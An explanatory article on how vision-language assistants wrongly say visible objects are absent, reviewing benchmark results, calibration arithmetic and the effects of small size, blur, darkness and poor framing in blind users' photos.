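# When AI vision assistants say a visible object is not there, and how they could express doubt instead

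## What a false denial is and how an assistant comes to answer

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Such models power the phone assistants that describe photographs and answer questions about them. When someone asks whether an object is in a photograph, the model may report an object that is absent or say that a visible object is absent. The second error is called a false denial, and researchers have studied it far less than the first.

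Suppose a blind user photographs a kitchen table and asks an AI assistant whether her keys are on it. The keys are at the blurry left edge of the photo, but a sighted person who looked closely would recognize them. The assistant answers, "No, there are no keys on the table." She cannot check the photo herself, so she goes to look in another room.

People do use assistants this way. *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 blind users of Be My AI, one of whom hunted for her keys in an unfamiliar room. Be My AI is the photo-describing feature of an app from Be My Eyes (2026), which counts more than a million blind and low-vision users across all its services, including calls to human volunteers. Microsoft's free app *Seeing AI* also describes photos and identifies products. General chatbots now work from a live camera as well. OpenAI added video to ChatGPT's voice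 mode in December 2024 (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, 2025), and Google launched a mode of Gemini Live for blind and low-vision users on 1 October 2026 (Keverenge, *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility*, 2026). In a 2025 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, 79% of blind and low-vision participants used AI to describe images or read text aloud, and about half of those users did so every day (Hanuschock and Silverman, *Innovation for Access*, 2026).

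### Four meanings of "no"

The user asked about a table. The assistant had a photograph of part of it, and part of that photograph was blurred. Its "no" could stand for any of four statements:

- The keys are not in the room.
- The keys are not in the picture.
- I do not see the keys.
- I cannot tell whether the keys are there.

A single photograph almost never supports the first claim. The keys may be outside the frame, under a newspaper or behind the fruit bowl. Blind users often have trouble getting what they need into the frame. In the diaries that Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues collected, the short conversations that failed were typically ones where the camera had missed what the user needed. Even the narrower claim that the keys are not on the table requires a picture of the whole tabletop with nothing covering it.

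A photograph can support the second statement, on one condition: the assistant would have found the keys if they had been in the picture. Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Let p be the chance, before anyone looks, that the keys are in the frame, and let d be the chance that the assistant detects them if they are. If it never invents keys, then after a search that finds nothing the chance that they are in the picture all the same is

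p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)).

If p is one half and d is 0.9, as it might be in a sharp, well-lit photo, the formula gives a 9% chance that the keys are there after the assistant has failed to find them. "The keys are not in the picture" is then a reasonable conclusion. At a blurred edge, d might be 0.3, and the chance that the keys are there is 41%. Finding nothing is therefore decent evidence of absence only in the sharp photo.

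"I do not see the keys" is a smaller claim than "the keys are not there". The user learns that the assistant didn't find them, but not why. That can be all a user wants. Another participant in the Be My AI study, who was looking for her TV remote, wished the app would just say "we don't see the remote", because she could then have moved on to the next picture faster instead of sifting through a long description. But in ordinary conversation, people often take "I don't see them" to mean "they aren't there". A sighted listener can check for herself, but a blind listener may also need to know the reason, for example that the left side of the photo is blurred.

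The fourth statement is about the quality of the evidence. It is compatible with the third, and the blurred photo of the table supports both. The first two statements are false, and so is the assistant's actual answer, "there are no keys on the table".

Yes/no tests cannot record these differences. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) instead lets models answer that an object is clearly visible, hard to see or not visible. On the original, unedited images, either of the first two answers counts as correct. The test mainly targets the opposite error, which is claiming to see something absent, by asking about an essential part that was edited out of each picture. None of the models correctly answered "not visible" more than 75% of the time. That result doesn't measure how often models make false denials, but the middle option is a simple way to let a model distinguish a poor view from an absence.

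### Names for the answers

The table lists terms for an assistant's possible replies. Except where noted, the keys are in the photo, at the blurred left edge.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False denial | A statement that an object is absent from an image in which it is visible | "No, there are no keys on the table." |
| Omission | Leaving a visible object out of a description without denying that it is there | Asked to describe the photo: "A wooden table with a mug and a newspaper." |
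| Fabrication | Reporting an object that is not in the image | For a photo with no keys in it: "Yes, your keys are next to the mug." |
| Abstention | Declining to answer because the evidence is insufficient | "I can't tell from this photo whether your keys are there." |
| Hedge | An answer that carries a mark of doubt | "I don't see any keys, but the left side is blurred." |

In the first definition, "visible" means that a sighted person looking at the same photo could pick the object out. If the keys were under the newspaper, "I see no keys in this picture" would be correct. If the photo were so blurry that nobody could recognize the keys, an assistant that answered with a flat "no" would not be making a false denial under the strict definition, but it would still be claiming more than the photo supports.

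An omission is not necessarily a mistake, because no description lists everything in view, but it can lead to a false denial. In the versions of Be My AI that Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues studied, users could ask a question only after the app had described the first photo of a conversation. Someone looking for her keys might hear about the mug and the newspaper but not the keys. She might then assume the keys were not there and never ask about them.

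Research papers do not always distinguish between leaving an object out and denying it. *Two Causes, Not One* (Si, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses "omission hallucination" for both. In its main example, a model is shown a photo of a person holding a spoon and answers "no" when asked whether there is a spoon in the image, which is a false denial by the definitions above. A published omission rate may therefore include both kinds of error, so readers need to check what the researchers asked the model before comparing that rate with other results.

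### From photograph to answer

Between the photo of the table and the word "no" there are four main steps.

The software first shrinks the photo if it exceeds the service's limits, then divides it into patches, the small squares that the model processes as units. OpenAI uses squares of 32 by 32 pixels for its current models, while Anthropic pads images for its Claude models to multiples of 28 pixels. The keys may then occupy a few patches, or share a single patch with the table edge.

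A neural network called an encoder then turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the edges, textures and shapes in that part of the image and, to some degree, the kind of object they belong to. Encoders usually combine information across patches, so the vector for a patch showing half a key ring also reflects the patches around it. The encoder doesn't produce a list of objects on the table that marks keys as present or absent. If the image is blurred, the vectors for the patches showing the keys may be very similar to those for a coin, a crumpled receipt or a shadow.

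In the third step, the language model receives these vectors and the words of the question. A mechanism called attention determines how strongly each part of the input influences the computation. When the question is about keys, the model should draw most heavily on the regions that resemble keys. The input usually includes earlier turns of the conversation too, so a description that left out the keys can influence the answer to a later question about them.

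Last, the model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Si and colleagues write the probability of each token as

p(yₜ | v, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where v is the image, x is the question and y₁ … yₜ₋₁ are the tokens already produced. To get there, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities: it raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that everything adds up to 1.

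If "Yes" and "No" are the only candidates for the first word and the score for "No" is higher by 0.4, "No" gets a probability of about 60%. If its score is higher by 4, it gets about 98%. A system that always outputs the likeliest token (greedy decoding) will produce "No" in both cases. Other systems draw a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so they would sometimes answer "Yes" in the close case. The user doesn't learn how close the scores were in either kind of system. Because each token depends on the ones before it, an answer that begins with "No" tends to continue with a consistent statement, such as "there are no keys on the table".

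Before they answer, many newer models may write out intermediate reasoning, or use tools to crop the photo and adjust its contrast, which gives them another look at the blurred edge. They still generate the final sentence token by token.

### Confidence and calibration

The 60% and 98% above are token probabilities, which are the probabilities a model assigns to words before outputting them. Developers can read these numbers from some systems, but the person holding the phone normally cannot. The numbers also depend on phrasing. A model that is about to deny that the keys are there might start with "No", "There" or "I", so the probability of a denial is spread over several openings.

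Stated confidence is the certainty a model expresses in its answer, either in words ("I'm fairly sure") or as a percentage ("I'm 90% sure there are no keys"). The model generates the "90" as it does any other token, rather than reading it off its internal probability, so the two can differ. For example, a model might assign "No" a probability of 60% and then continue with a sentence that expresses no doubt.

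Either number is useful only if it matches how often the model is right, which is called calibration. If a well-calibrated assistant gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, about 80 of them are correct. If only 60 are correct, the assistant is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Calibration describes a batch of answers, so nobody can judge it from one reply. An assistant can also be well calibrated without being accurate. If it answers yes-or-no questions by flipping a coin and always states 50% confidence, it is well calibrated, but its answers are useless.

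Good overall calibration can hide a problem with denials. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about whether an object is in a photo and states 80% confidence each time. Suppose also that every object present is visible.

| Answer | Times given | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 50 | 48 | 2 (fabrications) |
| "No" | 50 | 32 | 18 (false denials) |

Of the 100 objects, 66 were in the photos. The assistant confirmed 48 of these and denied the other 18. Its recall, the share of present objects that it reports as present, is 48 out of 66, or 73%. Its yes-rate, the share of questions that it answers "yes", is 50%. The correct answer was "yes" for 66% of the questions, so this assistant leans toward "no".

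The assistant was correct 80 times out of 100, which matched its stated confidence, so it would appear perfectly calibrated in a test that pooled all the answers. But its "yes" was right 96% of the time and its "no" only 64%. When this assistant says "no, I'm 80% sure", there is a 36% chance that the object is in the picture. A tester has to check the calibration of the "no" answers separately to find this.

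## How often models deny objects that are in the picture

In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) ran 17 openly available models on the most widely used test of whether a model correctly identifies what is in a photograph. The models denied between 4% and 23% of the objects that the test counts as present. After they corrected the test's labels, the range was 0.2% to 13%. The chance that a particular "no" is wrong can be much higher than these rates, because it also depends on how often the things people ask about are in the picture.

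### The standard test

The test is POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which Li, Du and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*. It uses 500 photographs from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes in which annotators marked 80 kinds of object. Each photograph has six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Three name objects that are present and three name absent ones, so a model that is always right has a yes-rate of 50%.

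POPE has three versions, called splits, of 3,000 questions each. They differ in how the absent objects are chosen:

- **Random:** any object that is not in the photograph.
- **Popular:** the objects that are most common in the whole collection but missing from this photograph.
- **Adversarial:** the missing objects that most often appear alongside the ones in the photograph, such as a refrigerator for a kitchen that doesn't have one.

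POPE uses the same questions about present objects in all three of its splits. It therefore tests fabrication at three levels of difficulty but false denial at only one, and nothing in its design makes the present objects hard to see.

This suited the most obvious problem of 2023, when three of the five models that Li and colleagues tested said "yes" to almost everything. One of them, LLaVA, an early open model, answered "yes" to between 95% and 99% of the questions. Another, MultiModal-GPT, had a recall of 100% and an accuracy of 50%, the same scores it would get by answering "yes" to every question. Such models almost never denied a visible object, but their "yes" was little or no evidence that an object was there.

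Some later models are biased toward answering "no" instead. *To See or To Please* (2026) reports results for nine models on 200 questions per split. Phi-3.5-Vision, a small Microsoft model, had an accuracy of 83% to 87% but answered "yes" to only 39% to 43% of the questions. If half the questions asked about objects that were present, these figures imply a recall of 76% on every split, so the model denied about a quarter of the objects labeled as present.

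Whether a model leans toward "yes" or "no" also depends on the question. A model that readily agrees that there is a bag in the picture may still deny that the bag is red. *H-POPE* (Pham and Schott, 2024) added questions about color, material and shape to those about objects. The 2023 model mPLUG-Owl answered "yes" to 93% of the object questions in the random setting but to only 45% of the attribute questions.

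### Why accuracy hides the direction of error

Two models in Neuhaus and Hein's results made almost the same number of mistakes on the adversarial split, using POPE's original labels:

| | PaliGemma-3B | Ovis2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.1% | 86.2% |
| Present objects denied, out of 1,500 | 340 | 170 |
| Absent objects reported, out of 1,500 | 78 | 245 |
| Recall | 77.3% | 88.7% |
| Yes-rate | 41.3% | 52.5% |

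By accuracy the two are interchangeable. For someone looking for her keys they are not, since PaliGemma-3B denied twice as many present objects.

Many papers publish only accuracy and the F1 score. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, and on a test where half the objects are present it contains enough information to recover the recall. If A is accuracy and r is recall, then F1 = r / (r + 1 − A), which rearranges to

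r = F1 × (1 − A) / (1 − F1).

*Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) gives accuracy and F1 for several models, including some from 2025. The last two columns below are derived from its adversarial results.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall (derived) | False "yes" on absent objects (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 79.0% | 73% | 15% |
| Gemma3n | 86.8% | 79% | 5% |
| InternVL3 | 86.4% | 80% | 7% |
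| Qwen3-VL-8B | 82.9% | 87% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 87.8% | 91% | 15% |

The objects present are the same in every split, so a model's recall should be the same too. It varies by less than a percentage point for all of these models except Qwen3-VL-8B, whose recall is 87% on two splits and 89% on the third. Qwen3-VL-8B is less accurate than InternVL3 but denies fewer of the objects that are present. Newer models are not consistently better at avoiding false denials, and ranking models by accuracy can put them in the wrong order for how well they avoid them.

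### Errors in the test itself

POPE takes its answers from COCO's annotations, some of which are wrong. Neuhaus and Hein had two people re-examine all 500 photographs and agree on new labels. Of the questions whose official answer was "yes", 9.3% were about an object that was not there, and another 13.8% were ambiguous. Annotators had marked parsley as broccoli, a scooter as a motorcycle, and a mouse and keyboard as a laptop. The "no" labels were much more accurate, with 1.7% wrong and 4.3% ambiguous. Those errors mostly involved objects that were hard to spot, such as people behind glass or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw.

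This imbalance inflates the count of false denials. A model that correctly says there is no broccoli on the plate is marked wrong if the label says there is. When Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels and dropped the ambiguous questions, the average number of misses per split fell from 210 to 64 for Ovis2-8B and from 340 to 157 for PaliGemma-3B. Recall rose from 86.0% to 94.6% for Ovis2-8B and from 77.3% to 86.7% for PaliGemma-3B. Any recall measured on the original labels, including the figures in the tables above, is therefore probably too low.

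Scoring software can distort the count in the other direction. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model from 2023 that researchers still use as a baseline. Its vocabulary has separate entries for "no", "No" and the same words with a space in front. One scoring method compares the model's internal scores for lower-case "yes" and "no" without a space, but the model never output either in answering 9,000 questions. On the adversarial split, this method counted 924 of the model's 1,644 "no" answers as "yes". The yes-rate rose from 45% to 76% and the number of false denials fell from 326 to 62, although the model's answers had not changed. Jayakumar and Thilak also checked six papers that report improvements on POPE, and none stated how it read the answers.

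### How likely a "no" is to be wrong

Recall measures how often a model reports an object that is present, but a user who has heard "no" wants to know whether to believe that answer.

Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 444 adversarial POPE questions. Its accuracy was 0.818 and its yes-rate was 0.430. Let r be recall and f the share of absent objects that the model says are present. With half the objects present, the yes-rate is (r + f)/2 and the accuracy is (r + 1 − f)/2. So r + f = 0.860 and r − f = 0.636, which gives r = 0.748 and f = 0.112. Chodavarapu's own figure for recall is also 0.748. In whole questions, the derived results are:

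| | Object present | Object absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model says "yes" | 166 | 25 |
| Model says "no" | 56 | 197 |

The model answered "no" 253 times, and 56 of those answers (22%) were wrong. Jayakumar and Thilak's run on the full split gives a similar rate, with 326 wrong out of 1,644 (20%).

Outside the test, half the objects people ask about need not be present. Someone who photographs the shelf where she always leaves her keys may have them in view nine times out of ten. If p is the share of photos that contain the object, the share of "no" answers that are wrong is

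p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

This calculation extends the earlier formula for a search that finds nothing to cover a model that sometimes reports absent objects. If 900 of 1,000 photos show the keys, then at LLaVA-1.5-7B's error rates, the model would deny the keys in about 227 of those 900 and correctly answer "no" for about 89 of the other 100. About 72% of its "no" answers would be wrong.

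The table shows the same calculation for other values of p and for Ovis2-8B, using that model's average error rates on the corrected labels. All the figures are derived.

| Share of photos that contain the object | Wrong "no" answers, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Wrong "no" answers, Ovis2-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 22% | 5% |
| 90% | 72% | 34% |

The LLaVA figures rest on uncorrected labels, so they are probably too high. But even if LLaVA's recall were 87%, about what PaliGemma-3B reached after the correction, 57% of its "no" answers in the last row would still be wrong. A larger uncertainty is that error rates from COCO may not apply to a blind user's photos. If those photos are blurrier or worse framed, recall could be lower and the share of wrong denials higher.

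In the 90% case, LLaVA-1.5-7B still answers about 76% of all questions correctly. Its mistakes are concentrated in the "no" answers, most of which are wrong because the keys are rarely missing.

### Fewer denials, more fabrications

One way to reduce false denials is to make a model say "yes" more often, which Chodavarapu's experiment did by accident. The experiment was meant to make LLaVA-1.5-7B better at identifying positions, colors, counts and the relations between objects through fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples. The training questions were all multiple choice and concerned only objects that were in the picture.

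On the adversarial split, recall rose from 74.8% to 88.7% and the yes-rate rose from 43.0% to 61.7%, but accuracy fell from 81.8% to 77.0%. Based on these figures, the share of absent objects that the model reported as present rose from about 11% to 35%. An earlier version of the training, which had a flaw in how it scored answers, raised recall to 97.3%, but the model reported about 75% of absent objects as present.

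On the random split, where the absent objects are less plausible, the corrected training raised accuracy by 2.6 points. So the same change in behavior counts as an improvement or a setback depending on which absent objects the tester chose.

The benefit of fine-tuning also depends on how often the object people ask about is present. At the adversarial error rates, if the object is in nine photos out of ten, the fine-tuned model would answer about 86% of questions correctly, up from 76% before fine-tuning, but about 61% of its "no" answers would be wrong. If the object is in only one photo out of ten, about 78% of its "yes" answers would be wrong, up from 57%. A user checking for a step in front of her and one looking for lost keys may want different trade-offs between missed and invented objects.

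Methods meant to reduce fabrication can make a model deny more of the objects that are present. In *Disentangling Semantic Attention from Structural Bias in the Attention Manifold* (2026), the proposed method cut the derived rate of false "yes" answers on POPE's random split from 19% to 3%. But recall fell from 85.0% to 79.0%, which means the model denied 21% of the present objects instead of 15%. Accuracy alone would not show this increase in denials, because it rose from 83.1% to 87.8%.

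*VaPR* (2025) describes a similar shift after training on pairs of better and worse answers. The original models favored "yes" on NaturalBench, a test built from paired questions and images, and the retrained ones favored "no". The paper attributes the change to better perception and reasoning. That may be right, but a model that denies more of what is in the picture would also answer "yes" less often, so the lower rate alone can't establish it.

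### Tests that cannot detect a false denial

Some well-known tests of object errors only include questions about things that aren't there. Lovenia, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Object Presence Evaluation (NOPE) to Measure Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, generated about 29,500 questions whose correct answer is "none", "nobody", "nowhere" or similar. All ten models they tested got fewer than 10% of them right, but a system that replied "none" to every one of these questions would get a perfect score. Lovenia and colleagues also asked the models ordinary questions about pictures, where "none" can be wrong, but they counted a wrong "none" as a general mistake, together with wrong colors and numbers.

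Removed-object tests have the same limitation. He, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, erased objects from images and asked models whether they could still see them. The models often said yes. The correct answer is always "no", so the test measures fabrication and can't detect when a model denies a visible object. The same is true of the edited images in *MissingBench-Verified*. To measure both errors, a tester would also have to ask about the object in the original image and publish those results separately.

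A test that asks about both present and absent objects can still be summarized in a way that hides denials. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) introduces POPEv2, which includes altered images, and a measure of how far a model's share of "yes" answers departs from 50%. On a balanced test, a model that denies 20% of present objects and says 20% of absent objects are present gets a perfect score of zero on that measure, because the two kinds of error cancel out.

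### What the newer tests find

Two recent benchmarks test models from the leading companies. The first is MIOH, which Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe in *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*. Each question is about several images, such as "In which image does a dog appear?" The table shows the models' accuracy on the questions about whether objects are present.

| Type of question | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average of all models |
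|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 91.4% | 83.0% | 62.4% |
| Misleading scenes without the object | 88.6% | 81.5% | 51.9% |
| Small or partly hidden objects | 78.4% | 80.7% | 51.5% |
| More images at once | 55.3% | 56.4% | 30.0% |

GPT-5 lost 13 points when the objects were small or partly hidden and 3 when the scene suggested an object that wasn't there. This would fit a model that is more likely to miss a visible object than to report an absent one. But Min and colleagues did not publish recall or yes-rates, and a wrong answer to "in which image?" may mean that the model chose the wrong picture rather than denied the object.

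*DO-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does separate the errors. It uses 124 artificially generated scenes, each of which contains one object that is unusual for the setting and lacks one that would be typical. Six of the ten questions per scene concern the object that is present. Three of these are about the full scene and begin with a false statement, which ranges from "I suspect there is no object in the image" to the same claim made with certainty. The other three are worded neutrally, with one about the full scene and two about closer views.

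| Model | Recall, all six questions | Precision | Present objects denied in close views, neutral question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.5% | 96.8% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 97.6% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.0% | 95.2% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash (preview) | 92.5% | 90.5% | 7.3% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 were nearly always right when they answered "yes", and most of their errors were false denials. Gemini 3 Flash made fewer false denials but more often reported objects that were not there. The small Qwen model's results depended heavily on the view and the wording. Its recall was 81% in the neutral close views, with an implied average of only about 26% across the four full-scene questions.

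Half of the questions behind the recall column push the model toward "no", and all the objects are out of place, so the column does not show an everyday error rate. In the last column, which is closer to a plain measurement of false denials, the three commercial models still denied 7% to 13% of objects that filled much of the view or stood among a few neighbors. Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure on 50 real photographs and again found that false statements increased denials and closer views reduced them.

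Neither benchmark covers the models that have since replaced these, so their results don't measure how often the leading assistants of late 2026 deny a visible object in an ordinary photo.

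## How size, blur, light and framing weaken the evidence

Most of the error rates above come from clear photographs of objects that are easy to see. Blind people's photos are often blurred or badly framed, and models recognize less in them. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on blind people's photos of household products. The best model, GPT-4.1, correctly identified 98.5% of products in photos without defects but only 74.9% in photos with defects, although the researchers could identify every product.

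### Small objects

A phone photo is often 4,032 pixels wide, and the keys on the kitchen table might take up 80 of those pixels. LLaVA-1.5, the 2023 model from the POPE results, works on much smaller images. According to Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*, it takes 336 by 336 pixels and divides them into 24 rows of 24 patches, each 14 pixels wide. Fitting the photo into 336 pixels divides every width by 12, so the keys end up

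80 × 336 / 4,032 ≈ 6.7 pixels wide, or 6.7 / 14 ≈ 0.48 of a patch.

If the keys are as tall as they are wide, they fill less than a quarter of one patch, and the tabletop fills the rest. Someone looking at the user's original photo would see a bunch of keys, but would probably see only a gray speck in the 336-pixel copy that the model received.

An object can be sharp enough for a person to recognize and still be too small for a model. Zhang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 and four other open models read numbers on a white background. They first varied the sharpness of the digits without changing their size. Accuracy rose steeply until the digits had about 8 pixels of real detail from top to bottom, roughly the point at which people can read them too, and then leveled off. Next they enlarged digits of that sharpness by up to 5.5 times, which adds no detail, and most of the models read the larger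 digits better. The researchers suggest that this happens because a larger object covers more patches, giving the network more information to combine, and because the captions used in training mostly describe the large things in a picture.

The position of the numbers also affected accuracy. Qwen-VL-Chat read them almost perfectly in most parts of the image, but its accuracy differed by 58 percentage points between locations.

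Later tests found the same weakness in tasks other than reading. In *CIVET* (2025), shrinking the objects lowered accuracy in most cases. Enlarging the whole image from 336 to 672 pixels helped with artificial objects, but doubling it again brought no significant gain. In *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?* (2026), Han, Chen and colleagues used objects covering at most 1,024 pixels (a 32-by-32 square) in road, aerial and underwater scenes. On multiple-choice questions about naming, counting and locating these objects, GPT-5.2, the best model, scored 59.0% and people scored 82.5%. The people's errors suggest that some of the difficulty lies in the photos, but the model also missed things that people could still see.

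### What higher resolution has changed

Newer models accept much larger images. Some open models cut a photo into tiles, process each tile at full resolution and add a small overview of the whole photo. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) worked out what current commercial services do with a 12-megapixel photo. The table applies their results to the 80-pixel keys.

| Model and setting | Width of the photo the model receives | Width of the keys | Keys in patches |
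|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | 336 pixels | 7 pixels | 0.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" setting | 1,824 pixels | 36 pixels | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2,212 pixels | 44 pixels | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | about 2,300 pixels | about 46 pixels | 0.75 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4,032 pixels | 80 pixels | 2.5 |

These models now receive the keys at 5 to 12 times the width LLaVA-1.5 did. Google doesn't publish the size of Gemini's patches. Vohra and Xu estimated the photo's width from the smallest text the model could read, and their estimate implies patches 60 to 70 pixels wide. The last column is therefore not a fair comparison between companies.

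Vohra and Xu also tested how small a text seven current models could read. Each image showed a random five-character code on a gray background, with a red ring around it to make it easy to find. On images 1,024 pixels wide, the models could read half the codes when the capital letters were about 4 to 6 pixels tall. On images 4,096 pixels wide, close to the size of a phone photo, the two OpenAI models still needed only 4 to 6 pixels at their default setting, while the other five needed 6.5 to 9. One of those five, Qwen3.8-27B, had received the image at full size, so shrinking the images can't be the only cause.

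Real scenes have to be searched, unlike a ringed code on a plain background, so keys 80 pixels wide may be harder to see than this standard suggests. Vohra and Xu asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photos, and Sonnet 5.5 answered 72.4% of them correctly from the whole photo. About half of the photos reached Claude without being shrunk. Cutting even these into tiles raised accuracy by 5 points for Sonnet 5.5 and by 12 for the smaller Haiku 5.5, so the models must have failed to use detail they already had.

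Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, measured how large an object has to be. They define its size as

S = m × s / t,

where m is the object's width in the original image, s is the factor by which the image shrinks and t is the width of a patch. For the keys in LLaVA-1.5, S is the 0.48 calculated above. Shi and colleagues showed 12 models an example of a target and asked them to mark every copy of it in an image. The size at which a model found half the targets ranged from below 0.3 patches to 1.28. Newer models need less: to reach a recall and precision of 90%, Gemini 3.8 needed targets 0.76 patches wide and Gemini 4 only 0.29, although both receive the same number of patches.

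Geometry also limits how much higher resolution can help. If a model receives the whole image, originally W by H pixels, and accepts at most N patches, then S cannot exceed m√(N/(WH)). Doubling the number of patches therefore makes an object at most 41% wider, and doubling the object's width takes four times as many patches. More pixels also don't always help. When Shi and colleagues sent large architectural drawings to GPT-5.6 in its high-resolution mode, its F1 score fell from 0.89 to 0.33.

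Small objects remain a problem even for the newest models in these tests. GPT-6.1 found 97% of the targets in whole architectural drawings, Gemini 4 found 85% and Claude Opus 5.5 found 83%. On a harder set of floor plans, they found 63%, 50% and 51% respectively. Failing to mark a target is an omission rather than a false denial, and drawings differ from everyday scenes such as a kitchen table. Still, a model that misses a symbol when told to find every copy has little basis for saying whether it is there.

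### Blur

Blur spreads the light from each point of an object over the pixels around it. If the phone's movement during the exposure shifts the image by 40 pixels, every point on the keys becomes a streak half as long as the keys are wide, and the teeth and the hole in the ring disappear. The model receives as many patches as before, but they no longer contain the details that distinguish keys from other small objects. A person may still recognize the keys from their color, rough outline and place on the table.

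The effect of blur depends on the resolution of the image the model receives. A smear 6 pixels wide in the original photo is half a pixel wide in LLaVA-1.5's smaller copy, where shrinking would have removed the fine detail anyway. A model that receives the full photo can lose more detail to the same smear.

Experiments show that mild artificial blur does little harm, but severe blur greatly reduces performance. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) reports that two small models each lost 3 percentage points when 100 images they had handled correctly were slightly blurred. *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions* (Velayuthan and Tavakkoli, 2025) compared several kinds of image damage and found that motion blur and heavy JPEG compression reduced performance dramatically.

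Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blurred images in seven steps until nobody could make out the outlines of objects. On RePOPE, the corrected version of POPE, overall accuracy fell sharply, yet about half of the answers stayed the same through every step, and more than 90% of these were correct. A model that drifted toward a single answer as the blur increased would produce much the same result, so the stable answers aren't necessarily a sign of robustness. If it ended up saying "no" to everything, it would keep all its original "no" answers, which are about half the total and mostly right. Drifting toward "yes" would have a similar effect, so these figures alone don't show whether blur causes false denials.

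### Darkness and glare

In dim light, the difference in brightness between the keys and the table shrinks faster than the random noise from the camera's sensor, so the keys become harder to distinguish from the noise. Phones often compensate with a longer exposure, which adds motion blur. Glare occurs when too much light reaches part of the sensor, such as when a lamp reflects off metal or a glossy label. The pixels there reach their maximum value and the detail is lost. A person can often make out an object in a dark photo, especially after brightening it, but neither a person nor a model can recover detail lost to glare.

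*DarkQA* (2025) tested models on questions about indoor scenes under simulated low light. Accuracy fell as the scenes got darker, even for GPT-4o, which performed best. Brightening the images first with enhancement software gave inconsistent results, so an assistant may still have trouble with a dark photo after it has been brightened enough for a person to see what's in it.

### Clutter and covered objects

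Clutter gives the model more to search without changing the object's own pixels, so keys in sharp focus may still be hard to find among pens, coins and chargers. A person can look over the table one part at a time, but a model that processes the photo only once has to pick the keys out from everything else in a single pass.

Shi and colleagues separated this effect from the effect of size. With targets of constant size, the open model Qwen3-VL found both targets when an image contained two, but only 22% of them when it contained 96. Part of that drop may come from having to report so many positions, but another test suggests that the search itself also gets harder. When they packed eight pieces of a drawing into one request at the same scale, GPT-5.6's recall fell from 77% to 47%, even though a typical request contained only four targets.

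Newer models do much better on crowded images. With 96 targets, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 57% and Sonnet 5.5 found all of them. GPT-6.1 showed no decline even with 324 targets.

Occlusion, where one thing covers part of another, removes some of the evidence. If a newspaper hides everything but the key ring, the patches that would have shown the keys show newsprint instead. A person can still infer the keys from the ring. There is less research evidence on how occlusion affects models than on size or blur. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* (2026) tested street scenes with added darkness, motion blur and occlusion, and found that descriptions often left out pedestrians and traffic signs that were present. But the omission rates were high in all conditions, so it is hard to tell how much occlusion added. The MIOH benchmark put small and partly hidden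 objects in one category, so its results can't separate the two. Some studies of damaged images leave out occlusion. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026), for example, combines blur, noise, compression and shrinking, and notes that this doesn't cover occlusion, low light, cropping or poor framing.

### Defects in blind people's photographs

Artificially damaged images usually start as good photographs. *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems* (Chiu, Zhao and Gurari, 2020) instead examined photos taken in practice. Five people rated each of 39,181 photos that blind users had sent to VizWiz, an app that connected them with sighted helpers. The last column shows how often the raters could not recognize what a photo showed. Its figures for framing and blur are derived from the published ones.

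| Defect | Share of all photos | Unrecognizable among photos with the defect |
|---|---|---|
| Framing (part of a needed item is missing) | 55.6% | 19% |
| Blur | 41.0% | 26% |
| Rotation | 17.5% | 8% |
| Too dark | 5.6% | just over 40% |
| Too bright | 5.3% | just over 40% |
| Obstruction, such as a finger over the lens | 3.6% | just over 40% |

A photo received a label if at least two of five raters chose it, so these figures include mild and disputed cases. At least two raters also marked about 48% of the photos as having no defects. Of all the photos, 14.8% were unrecognizable, so a flat "no" about one of them would not count as a false denial. People could recognize the content of the other 85%, often despite a defect. The photos are from 2020 or earlier, and better phone cameras may have reduced blur and darkness since then, but a better sensor doesn't correct poor framing.

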